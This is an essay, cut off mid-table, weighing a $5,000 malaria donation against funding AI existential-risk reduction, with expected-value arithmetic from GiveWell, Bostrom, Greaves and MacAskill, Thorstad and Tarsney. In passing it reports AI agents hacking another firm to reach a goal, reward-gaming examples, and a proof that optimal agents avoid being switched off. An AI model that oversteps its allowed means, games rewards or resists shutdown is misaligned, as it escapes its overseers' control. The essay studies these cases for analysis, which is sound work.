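# Saving one life today or reducing existential risk from AI: the thought experiments, and whether anyone faces the choice

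## What choice do these thought experiments pose?

Moral philosophers, and donors who want their money to do as much good as it can, sometimes compare two uses of the same sum. One is a health programme that prevents deaths cheaply and has good evidence behind it, typically the distribution of bed nets against malaria. The other is work that might very slightly lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe that ends human history or ruins it for good. The second use can seem far better by simple arithmetic. Yet many people feel that a donor who lets a child die for the sake of a tiny chance of preventing catastrophe has made a mistake.

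Suppose a donor has $5,000, a round number chosen for illustration, and can give it to only one of two groups. A malaria charity would use it to save one child's life. A research group would use it for work that slightly lowers the chance of human extinction from AI. Which gift is better?

Several terms recur in answers to this question. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part of the definition covers futures in which people survive but civilisation stagnates for ever, or in which a few rulers or machines permanently set it on a bad course. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 20 people has an expected value of two lives. Expected value is attractive here because it measures a certain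 rescue and a small chance of saving many people in the same unit. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that the effect on the long-term future is the most important feature of our actions today, so a strong longtermist needs a special reason to give to the malaria charity, while other longtermists may well give to it without one.

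### The price of saving a life

The $5,000 in the example is close to what the best evidence suggests. GiveWell (2021), which evaluates charities, publishes estimates of the average cost of preventing one death, last updated in November 2025. For grants from 2022 to 2024, it estimates $5,500 for malaria nets, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, each rounded up to the nearest $500.

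A net costs about $6 to deliver. Charity appeals have sometimes treated the price of a net as the price of saving a life, and GiveWell (2017) cites one that counts a $100 gift for nets as ten lives saved. Saving a life costs far more than a net because most of the children who sleep under a new net would have survived without it. $5,000 pays for about 830 nets, which save one life on average among all the people who sleep under them, and nobody will ever learn which child was saved.

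The cost of saving a life also varies a good deal around these averages. GiveWell made two grants in March 2024 for the same malaria medicine, at an estimated cost of about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. The effect of a donor's gift depends on what the next dollar achieves (the marginal dollar), which can differ greatly from the average for the money already spent. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, a charity spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst and saves 200 lives at $5,000 each, then spends another $2 million in areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but someone who gives after the first million pays $8,000. GiveWell describes its estimates as often highly uncertain, but they are still far better founded than any figure for reducing existential risk from AI.

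### Why extinction, and how likely?

Researchers who think AI could cause extinction mostly fear a loss of control. Developers now sell AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent may reach its goal by means its makers would have forbidden. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) mentions a case from that summer, when some 700 agents inside the company OpenAI hacked another firm to solve a problem. These researchers fear that if a system far more capable than any human, able to design viruses or seize infrastructure, failed in the same way, nobody could correct it. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, wrote in September 2026 that the field has no plan yet for doing this with superhuman systems. He put the chance that AI kills everyone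 within a decade above 10%, but rated the risk from current models as low. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the 10% estimate was his personal view, not the company's.

Other estimates run from almost nothing to near certainty. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, and released the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that 1,489 of them estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%. About a quarter of the researchers said 25% or more. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, puts the lower quartile at 1%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates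 by well-known individuals, from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, who writes on AI safety. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are nearer the low end. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 they gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and that AI accounted for about three of those five percentage points.

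There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and the question covered more than extinction. An opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objected to the framing of the previous survey, from 2023. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it assigned three differently worded questions at random and that each produced a median of 5% or 10%. That is a fair answer to the complaint about wording, but it does not show that the respondents are in a position to know the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found in a survey that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but adds in International Business Times' *Five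 Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

These figures concern the size of the risk, but a donor with $5,000 needs to know how much of that risk the gift would remove. A donor who puts the danger at 50% but thinks no research will help should buy nets, while one who puts it at 1% and knows of a neglected and promising line of work might not.

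### Dyson's Wager

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2020) contains the purest version of the choice in the philosophical literature, though it doesn't involve AI. A donor has $2,000 and can give it to one of two charities. The first distributes bed nets, and the donor is certain that the extra $2,000 will let it prevent exactly one more death from malaria. The second does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the very distant future of the universe. The case is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed positronium as a medium for computation.

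If the universe has the right structure, which Wilkinson thinks it probably does not, positronium computers could run happy minds forever. There is then a tiny probability that the research succeeds only because of the donor's $2,000 and leads to infinitely many blissful lives.

Expected value theory, the view that one option is better than another exactly when its expected value is greater, favours the research. Saving one life for certain has an expected value of one life, while any probability above zero of creating infinitely many lives has an infinite expected value. The argument also works with finite numbers. Suppose that the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, a number larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The research still has the greater expected value if success would create more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Even if the $2,000 spent on nets saved a billion people, the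 research would have the greater expected value if success created enough lives.

The calculation needs a theory of value as well as a theory of risk. Wilkinson mostly uses totalism, on which the value of an outcome increases in proportion to the total value of all the lives in it, without limit. But he argues that almost any plausible theory of value gives similar verdicts in suitably altered cases. The general principle is fanaticism, which says that for any certain good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, a chance of some larger good at that probability is better than the certain good. Wilkinson finds the verdict in Dyson's Wager counterintuitive, but he defends fanaticism with arguments that do not assume expected value theory.

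### Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point

Dyson's Wager is about creating extra lives in a universe that probably could not hold them, whereas the other standard case is about losing a future that we might expect to have, barring disaster. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the greater difference between the first two outcomes. He saw it between the last two, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and civilisation might have nearly all of its history still to come.

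Bostrom attaches numbers to this. Like Parfit, he supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and he adds that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably at any one time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or at a hundred years each

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now cut the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million. The expected gain is

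10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

which is a hundred million lives, or a hundred times a million. This is the source of the much-quoted claim that so slight a reduction in risk is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ as a cautious figure because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both, he arrives at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He then supposes that this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, and values a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His own inputs give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰, so the published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. The numbers are so large that this error does not change his conclusion.

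The argument rests on assumptions about value that Bostrom states and calls a simplification. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, that it makes no difference when a life takes place, and that it makes no difference whether the person already exists. Many philosophers reject the last assumption. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so creating happy people is not in itself a benefit, and most of the 10¹⁶ lives don't count. People alive now still count, because extinction would kill them too. In this respect, a case about AI extinction has broader appeal than Dyson's Wager.

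Bostrom is also more cautious than others who use his numbers. He writes that one "might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk outweighs any ordinary good, and he recommends avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb for people acting from impersonal concern for humankind. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, repeats the comparison but cautions that Bostrom does not necessarily endorse its conclusion. The comparison weighs an amount of risk, from any cause, against a number of deaths, and it includes no donor or budget. Applying it to the donor with $5,000 requires a further claim about how much risk $5,000 can remove. That claim is easy to overlook, but whether funding AI research does more good than buying nets depends largely on it.

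### What the cases hold fixed

Kowalczyk offers a smaller, simpler case. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat must choose which one to head for. The boat is sure to reach the small island, where one person lives. Four people live on the large island, but the sea around it is calm enough to cross only one time in three. Going to the small island saves one person, while going to the large one saves four-thirds of a person in expectation but most likely saves nobody.

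Readers accept the simplifications in these thought experiments because they can see the purpose. No one objects, for example, that a captain would radio for a second boat. Kowalczyk wants to isolate the principle governing how the number of people saved trades off against the chance of saving them. Wilkinson is testing theories to see what someone who rejects fanaticism has to accept instead, and a strange case works as well for that as a familiar one. Bostrom also has a practical aim. He argues that altruism is scarce and that people should use it where it achieves most. A writer who puts the choice to a donor, as in the $5,000 example, wants the answer to carry over to an actual gift, and so relies much more on the same five simplifications.

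- A fixed budget. The donor has $5,000 and no more, just as the captain has one boat. Without a limit the sensible course is to pay for both, and nobody finds out how the two goods rank. For a donor, the limit also makes plain what the research costs, which is a child's life.

- Exactly two options. The donor may not split the gift, look for a third charity or wait a year. If a compromise were available many people would take it, and their answer would then tell us about their liking for compromise. Two options force a ranking.

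- Known probabilities. Expected value theory gives a definite verdict only when it has numbers to work on, so a test of the theory has to supply them. Wilkinson needs very little, just a probability above zero that he can make as small as he likes. A donor needs an actual figure. Bostrom himself writes that most of the existential risk in this century may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method assigns a precise probability, and Kowalczyk adds that with very small probabilities even a slight error in the estimate can reverse the verdict.

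- A certain rescue. This puts the theory under the greatest strain, because the donor cannot take comfort in the thought that the child might have died anyway. It also gives the case its emotional force when the audience is a donor. Wilkinson grants in a footnote that no real donor can be certain of saving a life, and says that he assumes it for simplicity. Drop the assumption and the choice is between two gambles, one with far better odds than the other.

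- No side effects. The child grows up without making the world any safer or more dangerous, and research that fails leaves nothing useful behind. Each option then contains a single good, and a preference between the options is a preference between those goods. The real world may not be so tidy. One might argue, Bostrom writes, that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on the total amount of existential risk, whether it raises or lowers that risk, is almost certainly larger than the direct benefit of saving them. If that argument is sound, a donor comparing the two gifts in earnest would have to ask what fewer deaths from malaria do to the chance of extinction.

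## How does the arithmetic come out?

Money spent on AI risk saves more lives in expectation than the same money spent on health when

lives at stake × fall in the probability of extinction > money spent ÷ cost per life saved.

The left-hand side is the number of lives the research would save on average, allowing for the high chance that it makes no difference. The right-hand side is the number a health charity would save with the same money. The break-even reduction is the fall in probability that makes the two sides equal. By this reckoning, a donor who expects the research to reduce the probability by more than that should fund it.

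If a $5,000 donation to a charity saves one life, spending the same money on AI risk breaks even when it reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 8 billion, because extinction would kill all of the about 8 billion people alive today. If we instead count the 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) people who might live in future, the break-even reduction is 1 in 10¹⁴.

These numbers are hard to think about, mainly because $5,000 is so little money. At the same price, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives, so for people alive today the break-even reduction is

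200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000025,

which is 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. With 10¹⁴ people at stake it is 1 in 500 million. The rate per dollar hasn't changed, but the question is now one on which a person could have an opinion: would a billion dollars of well-chosen research make extinction less likely by 1 in 40,000? The answer carries over to a $5,000 gift if the gift achieves its proportionate share. It may do so only on average, since most small gifts change nothing and a few allow a project to go ahead.

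### Greaves and MacAskill's calculation

The best-known attempt to fill in the formula is *The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). They estimate that bed nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do within the next hundred years or so. They deliberately leave out effects that nets might have on later centuries. They measure value by total welfare and rank options by expected value, but argue that their conclusion holds under several changes to these assumptions.

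They take six scenarios for the number of future lives from another researcher, Toby Newberry. The first assumes that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. "Digital life" means conscious minds that run on computers.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
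| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

An average over these scenarios depends almost entirely on the largest one that a person takes seriously. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill settle on 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which they consider too low, and they repeat every calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust speculation about space. The lowest figure gives no weight at all to space settlement or digital minds. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, reach the same 10¹⁴ by another route. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people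 living in each century:

10⁷ centuries × 10¹⁰ people × 10⁻³ = 10¹⁴ people.

The estimate for AI has two steps. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, over the coming century, at 0.1% or more. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ future people,

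10¹⁴ lives × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁹ lives,

so the billion dollars saves a billion lives, at a dollar each. Nets cost 4,000 times as much per life. The paper makes similar calculations for preparing against pandemics and for finding dangerous asteroids, and the results per $100 are as follows.

| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10¹² | 1,000,000 | 100 |
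| Pandemic preparedness | 200,000,000 | 200 | 0.02 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, where the future is smallest, AI safety is the only one of the three that beats the nets. It also has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figure starts from counts of objects in the sky, and the pandemic figure from published estimates of the risk and of what better health systems would cost. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They can defend the 0.1% as cautious, because the expert judgements they cite mostly lie between 1% and 10%, but their other figure, the 1%, rests only on their own judgement.

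Greaves and MacAskill's AI catastrophes also include some that people survive. In one, a dictator uses advanced AI to make his regime permanent. In another, an AI system takes control and fills the galaxy with minds whose lives go badly. They count such outcomes as equivalent to the loss of all future lives. This matters little when the calculation covers the whole future, but a good deal when it covers only people alive now.

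### Counting only people alive now

On a person-affecting view, about 8 billion lives are at stake, and Greaves and MacAskill's own figures then favour the nets. Reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 people in expectation, so the billion dollars saves lives at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving them with nets.

That result depends on the deliberately low figure for the risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, the bottom of the expert range, and $1 billion still prevents one catastrophe in a hundred. The risk falls by 0.01 percentage points, which saves 800,000 people at $1,250 each. If the chance is 10%, the top of that range, the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points and the cost is $125 a life. Under the same one-in-a-hundred guess, research saves lives for less than a charity that spends $5,000 on each, as long as the chance of catastrophe is above 0.25%.

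Carl Shulman, who has written widely on existential risk, says that a programme that cuts extinction risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion does better than the best health charities, even if future generations count for nothing. One per cent of 7.8 billion people is 78 million, and saving that many lives at $3,000 each would cost $234 billion. With today's population of about 8 billion and $5,000 a life, the threshold rises to $400 billion.

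| | Price of one percentage point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk, $1 billion prevents 1% of cases | $10 billion | $125 |
| 1% risk, $1 billion prevents 1% of cases | $100 billion | $1,250 |
| Shulman's threshold | $234 billion | $3,000 |
| Threshold at $5,000 a life | $400 billion | $5,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures | $1 trillion | $12,500 |

The costs in the last column are all somewhat too favourable to research. Most of today's adults would already have died of other causes by the time of a catastrophe in 2090, and some existential catastrophes would leave people alive. Malaria also mostly kills young children, who lose more years of life than the average victim of extinction would. These corrections could easily matter at $1,250 a life, but only a much larger error would change the conclusion at $125. If the lower figures are roughly right, the case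 for funding research doesn't depend on the distant future, and some critics of the whole comparison rely on this point.

### The guess about risk per dollar

Every one of these results depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Researchers can compare villages that received nets with villages that didn't, but they can't compare civilisations that funded AI safety with ones that didn't. Such guesses can differ widely even for asteroids, a hazard that is well understood. Greaves and colleagues cite a proposal for a $20 billion deflection system that would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. With 10¹⁴ future people, that saves 50 million lives at $400 each. In the other paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider spending up to $1.2 billion to find the remaining very large asteroids. They combine a 1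 in 150 million chance of impact, a 1% chance that the impact would kill everyone and a 5% cut in that chance if astronomers saw the asteroid coming. For the same 10¹⁴ people, this saves about 330 lives at about $3.6 million each.

The projects are different, but they address the same danger, and Greaves and MacAskill contributed to both calculations. The costs per life differ by a factor of 9,000. Assuming 10¹⁴ future people, research is ahead of nets by a factor of 4,000, so a 9,000-fold error in the AI estimate would reverse the comparison. It would not do so with 10¹⁸ or 10²⁴ people.

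The guess could also have the wrong sign, meaning that the money would raise the risk. In 2021 Greaves and colleagues cited OpenAI as an organisation working to align AI systems with the right values. Five years later, OpenAI's agents hacked another firm. This illustrates how hard it can be to fund safety at a developer without also helping it to build more dangerous systems, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's safety work was harmful. If a grant has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect is only a fifth of the reduction its supporters hope for.

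The effect of an extra dollar also depends on how much money the field already has. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it, and they call this neglect crucial to their argument. Their hypothetical billion would have paid for more than three decades of such grants. The field has more money now. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, has alone received over $600 million. The best projects may therefore already have funding, though the larger field has also found more projects to fund. A donor in 2026 can't tell from either change how far the old estimate of an extra dollar's effect has moved.

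Greaves and MacAskill reply to readers who think the guess is worthless that society could pay for research into which interventions work, or save its money until a good opportunity appears. If there is a fair chance that better information would identify a very effective way to reduce the risk, then getting that information has a high expected value, even if no existing project does. A critic who rejects this has to make the strong claim that nothing available now helps and that further investigation is very unlikely to find anything that would. But the reply no longer supports giving to AI safety research as such, only to whoever is best placed to judge it.

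### Doubts about the danger itself

A programme can at most eliminate a risk, so the arithmetic also depends on how dangerous AI is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines one of the two main arguments that the danger is large. That argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so capable AI systems with many different goals will seek it, and some will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently.

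Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes catastrophe likely. He points out that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Anyone arguing that catastrophe is likely has to show that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the permanent subjection of humanity to get it.

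Thorstad finds that the usual evidence falls short of this. In one experiment, designers rewarded a system for the height of a red brick's bottom face, hoping it would learn to stack the brick on another, but it turned the brick over instead. In another, a program that had learned to open chests with keys went on to hoard the keys. Both systems were very simple, whereas language models contain a great deal of information about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

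He also discusses a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows that, for most ways of shuffling the same rewards among outcomes, the best policy keeps options open, which usually means avoiding being switched off. Thorstad replies that a count of shuffles is little evidence of which goals training will produce. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would have him robbing old ladies, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming a robber.

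The exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence because it shows how a model answers a question, not how an agent acts during a task. The hacking by OpenAI's agents is stronger evidence, and it counts against Thorstad. But nothing in the episode resembles an attempt to disempower humanity, and Thorstad's objection is to the step from one to the other. He concludes only that leading arguments fail to establish the danger, not that the danger is small, and he offers no probability of his own. He does say that such doubts may make other causes, including poverty and global health, relatively more attractive.

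The size of the advantage depends on whose lives the donor counts. If $1 billion cuts the chance of catastrophe by a relative 1%, a donor who cares only about people alive now should switch to nets once that chance falls below 0.25%, and someone persuaded by Thorstad might well put it lower than that. A donor who also counts 10¹⁴ future people should switch only if the chance falls below 1 in 5 million. Doubts about the danger are therefore unlikely to change a convinced longtermist's mind, though doubts about how long the future will be might.

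### If every century is dangerous

At ten billion people a century, an expected future of 10¹⁴ people lasts 10,000 centuries. But people who worry about AI often think this century is very dangerous, and if later centuries are just as dangerous, humanity will not last nearly that long. Thorstad (2023) shows in *High risk, low reward* that this has a surprising effect on the value of reducing risk.

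Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later risks as they are. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v for this century, v times the chance of surviving the next one, and so on:

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v ÷ r.

The cut raises the chance of getting through this century by f × r. The gain is therefore

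(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The level of risk, r, cancels out, because a higher r means more danger to remove but a proportionally shorter future if we survive. Halving the risk this century is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Even removing it completely gains only one century's value, which at ten billion lives a century is a ten-thousandth of 10¹⁴. Removing a trillionth of this century's risk would gain a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad observes that lifting a few people out of poverty might well do more good.

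Pessimism about the risk lowers the value of reducing it by a fixed number of percentage points. The gain is the reduction multiplied by v ÷ r, so a cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth one-hundredth as much when the risk is 20% a century as when it is 0.2%.

None of this is enough to put the nets ahead. Take Greaves and MacAskill's fall of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion, and suppose that the total risk from all causes is 20% in every century. The gain is

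10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁰ lives ÷ 0.2 = 500,000 lives,

or $2,000 a life. Research is still about twice as good as nets at $4,000, though no longer thousands of times as good. With a lead that small, a modest error in the guess about risk per dollar would decide the matter. Thorstad himself allows that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable. His target is the claim that its value is astronomical.

He tries several changes to the model that might restore the larger numbers. The gain rises if later centuries are more valuable, because more people live in them or live better. With a 20% risk per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century of life at today's value if value grows in proportion to time, four and a half centuries if it grows with the square of time, and about 60 if it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in all directions. With a 0.2%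 risk, the gains are 50, about 50,000 and 75 million centuries, so growth helps far more when the risk is low. Reducing the risk in every century helps less than one might expect, since with a 20% risk, a 10% cut for all time is worth just over half a century.

Reducing the risk now is worth far more if the risk will later fall, as many of the people who think it is high expect. On this view, humanity is living through a "time of perils", a phrase taken from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It has acquired the power to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to control that power, but if it survives the next few centuries it will be much safer. Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% in each century after that. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the later risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth 160. These high values depend on the dangerous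 period being short. If it lasts ten centuries, they drop to 2.8 and about 27, and if it lasts fifty, both drop to a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not reach safety whatever anyone does now.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect humanity to reach safety in time, and finds each inconclusive. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. He replies that the trends people cite, such as declining prejudice or better institutions for representing future generations, are far too weak to cut the risk a hundredfold. The second is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which a society spends more on safety as it grows richer, since it has more to lose and gains less from extra consumption. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas AI and engineered diseases come from new technology. The model also requires societies to spend optimally, which they have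 never done on global risks. The third is space settlement, which would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes but probably not from a hostile AI in the same solar system.

Thorstad leaves aside a fourth reason, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by giving someone, or something, the power to manage all the other risks. He says the issue is too large for one paper, but it may be the most important of the four for a donor choosing between nets and AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill argue that whatever gains control through superintelligent AI could keep it for as long as civilisation lasts, because software can copy itself and doesn't age. If so, a good outcome might be as permanent as a bad one. This is speculative too, but it at least explains how the risk could fall sharply and soon.

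A longtermist can also reply that the case for AI spending doesn't require confidence that the future will be safe. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that the dangerous period ends after two centuries, with a risk of 0.01% from then on, and the risk otherwise stays at 20% forever. Averaged over the two possibilities, the cost per life saved by the AI spending in the example falls from $2,000 to about $12, and nearly all the value comes from the less likely possibility.

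### When saving a child changes the future too

The comparisons so far count the whole future on one side and a single life on the other. Alexandrie and Eden question that asymmetry in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). A child who survives malaria may have children and grandchildren. Whether the population stays larger as a result depends on what determines how many children people have.

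In standard economic models, parents decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, not on the size of the population. If a war killed half the population and destroyed half of all machines, buildings and other capital, the survivors would earn about what they earned before and have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population would permanently be half of what it would otherwise have been. Likewise, saving one person and adding enough capital to keep wages the same makes the population permanently larger by 1 part in 8 billion.

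Alexandrie and Eden put the price at about $45,000: $5,000 for nets and $40,000 for capital. If there are 10²⁴ future people, $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. That is more than a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic preparedness, and a little over a quarter of their figure for AI safety.

This comparison doesn't depend on how many people are to come, because making every future generation larger by 1 in 8 billion gains exactly as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 8 billion. The chapter also considers the possibility that family size depends on social norms alone. In that case the capital would be unnecessary and the price would be $5,000. The break-even reduction would then be the same as in the calculation for people alive today, and nets would be two and a half times as cost-effective as AI work is on Greaves and MacAskill's figure.

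These results are fragile. In the model associated with Thomas Malthus, scarce natural resources limit the population, which returns to its ceiling after any loss or gain, so saving a child has no lasting effect on population size. Alexandrie and Eden call their package of nets and capital unconventional and do not recommend it, but offer it to show that money might affect the whole future in ways other than changing extinction risk. A sceptic can fairly object that no theory of family size deserves trust over millions of years, but estimates of 10²⁴ future people also depend on assumptions about a similar span.

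### Effects that fade

Both sides of that comparison assume that a change made today will last. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers the possibility that it won't. Preventing extinction now improves the distant future only if humanity goes on surviving and the loss would otherwise have been permanent. If a different catastrophe kills everyone 200 years later, the earlier rescue gained only 200 years. The gain would also be temporary if another intelligent species would have evolved after our extinction and built a civilisation just as good as ours.

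We have good reason to doubt that anyone can foresee effects over such periods. Studies of political and economic forecasting find that experts often do little better than chance, and that their accuracy declines the further ahead they forecast. Tarsney adds that there are hardly any historical examples of people who correctly predicted the effects their actions would have even a few centuries later.

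His model represents this with a constant chance per year, r, that some event cancels the difference the intervention made. The difference has a probability of e^(−rt) of still existing after t years, and it lasts 1 ÷ r years on average. If r is 1 in 1,000, the difference lasts an average of a thousand years, even if the universe remains habitable for much longer.

The value of that depends on how the future grows, and Tarsney compares two possibilities. If humanity stays on Earth and each year is worth about the same, the expected benefit is proportional to 1 ÷ r, so halving r doubles it. If people settle other star systems at a steady speed in every direction, the volume of space they occupy grows with the cube of time. The expected benefit is then roughly proportional to 1 ÷ r⁴, so halving r multiplies it by about sixteen.

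Tarsney chooses assumptions that are unfavourable to longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper lists those about the speed of space travel, the number and quality of future lives, and the difficulty of reducing existential risk. It adds that holding r constant is another. Anyone who expects a time of perils to end would expect r to fall, and the benefit would then last much longer.

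Even so, the longtermist option does well in expected value once Tarsney allows for uncertainty about r. In a talk on the paper, Tarsney described longtermism as mostly robust to the challenge. For example, suppose a person thinks there is a 99% chance that r is 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1 in a million. The difference then lasts about 11,000 years on average, and about 10,000 of those years come from the 1% chance. If humanity settles the stars, that 1% chance accounts for practically all of the expected benefit.

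Tarsney therefore concludes that, for someone willing to maximise expected value in every case, the case for longtermism holds despite the difficulty of prediction. On some plausible views of the world, though, it holds only because of minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. A donor who won't base the decision on such probabilities needs evidence that the future is more stable, or easier to influence, than those views imply.

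## Should a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweigh a certain life?

A donor who won't let minuscule probabilities decide the matter rejects fanaticism, the principle that Wilkinson defends with Dyson's Wager. In symbols, it says that for any value v and any probability ε above zero, there is some finite value V such that

V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

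If value has no upper limit, expected value theory implies that any chance of a large enough benefit, however small the chance, outweighs saving one life for certain. If saving the life has value v, a chance ε of getting V has a higher expected value, ε × V, whenever V is greater than v ÷ ε. If value has an upper limit, there may be no outcome good enough to make up for the low probability. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call almost the same principle "recklessness" and point out that, given expected value theory, it holds exactly when value is unbounded.

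Fanaticism is a much weaker claim than expected value theory, because it requires only that some benefit V, at probability ε, be large enough to outweigh a certain benefit v, without specifying how large. A fanatic could require V to be a million times v ÷ ε, and so still buy bed nets on many estimates of what AI research achieves. But someone who denies fanaticism has to accept that at some probability, no benefit is large enough to outweigh the certain one.

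The principle seems absurd to many people. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are bad. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million, and subjects in another study would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a reason to trust the intuition less, but they don't support the principle itself.

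### A chain of good trades

Suppose a rescuer is certain to save one person, but can trade this for a 90% chance of saving 100 people. That looks like a good trade. The next offer is an 81% chance of saving 10,000. Each later offer also gives up a tenth of the remaining chance and multiplies the number of people by a hundred.

| Trades made | Chance of success | People saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
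| 0 | certain | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 100 |
| 2 | 81% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 73% | 1,000,000 |
| 22 | just under 10% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 132 | under 1 in a million | 10²⁶⁴ |

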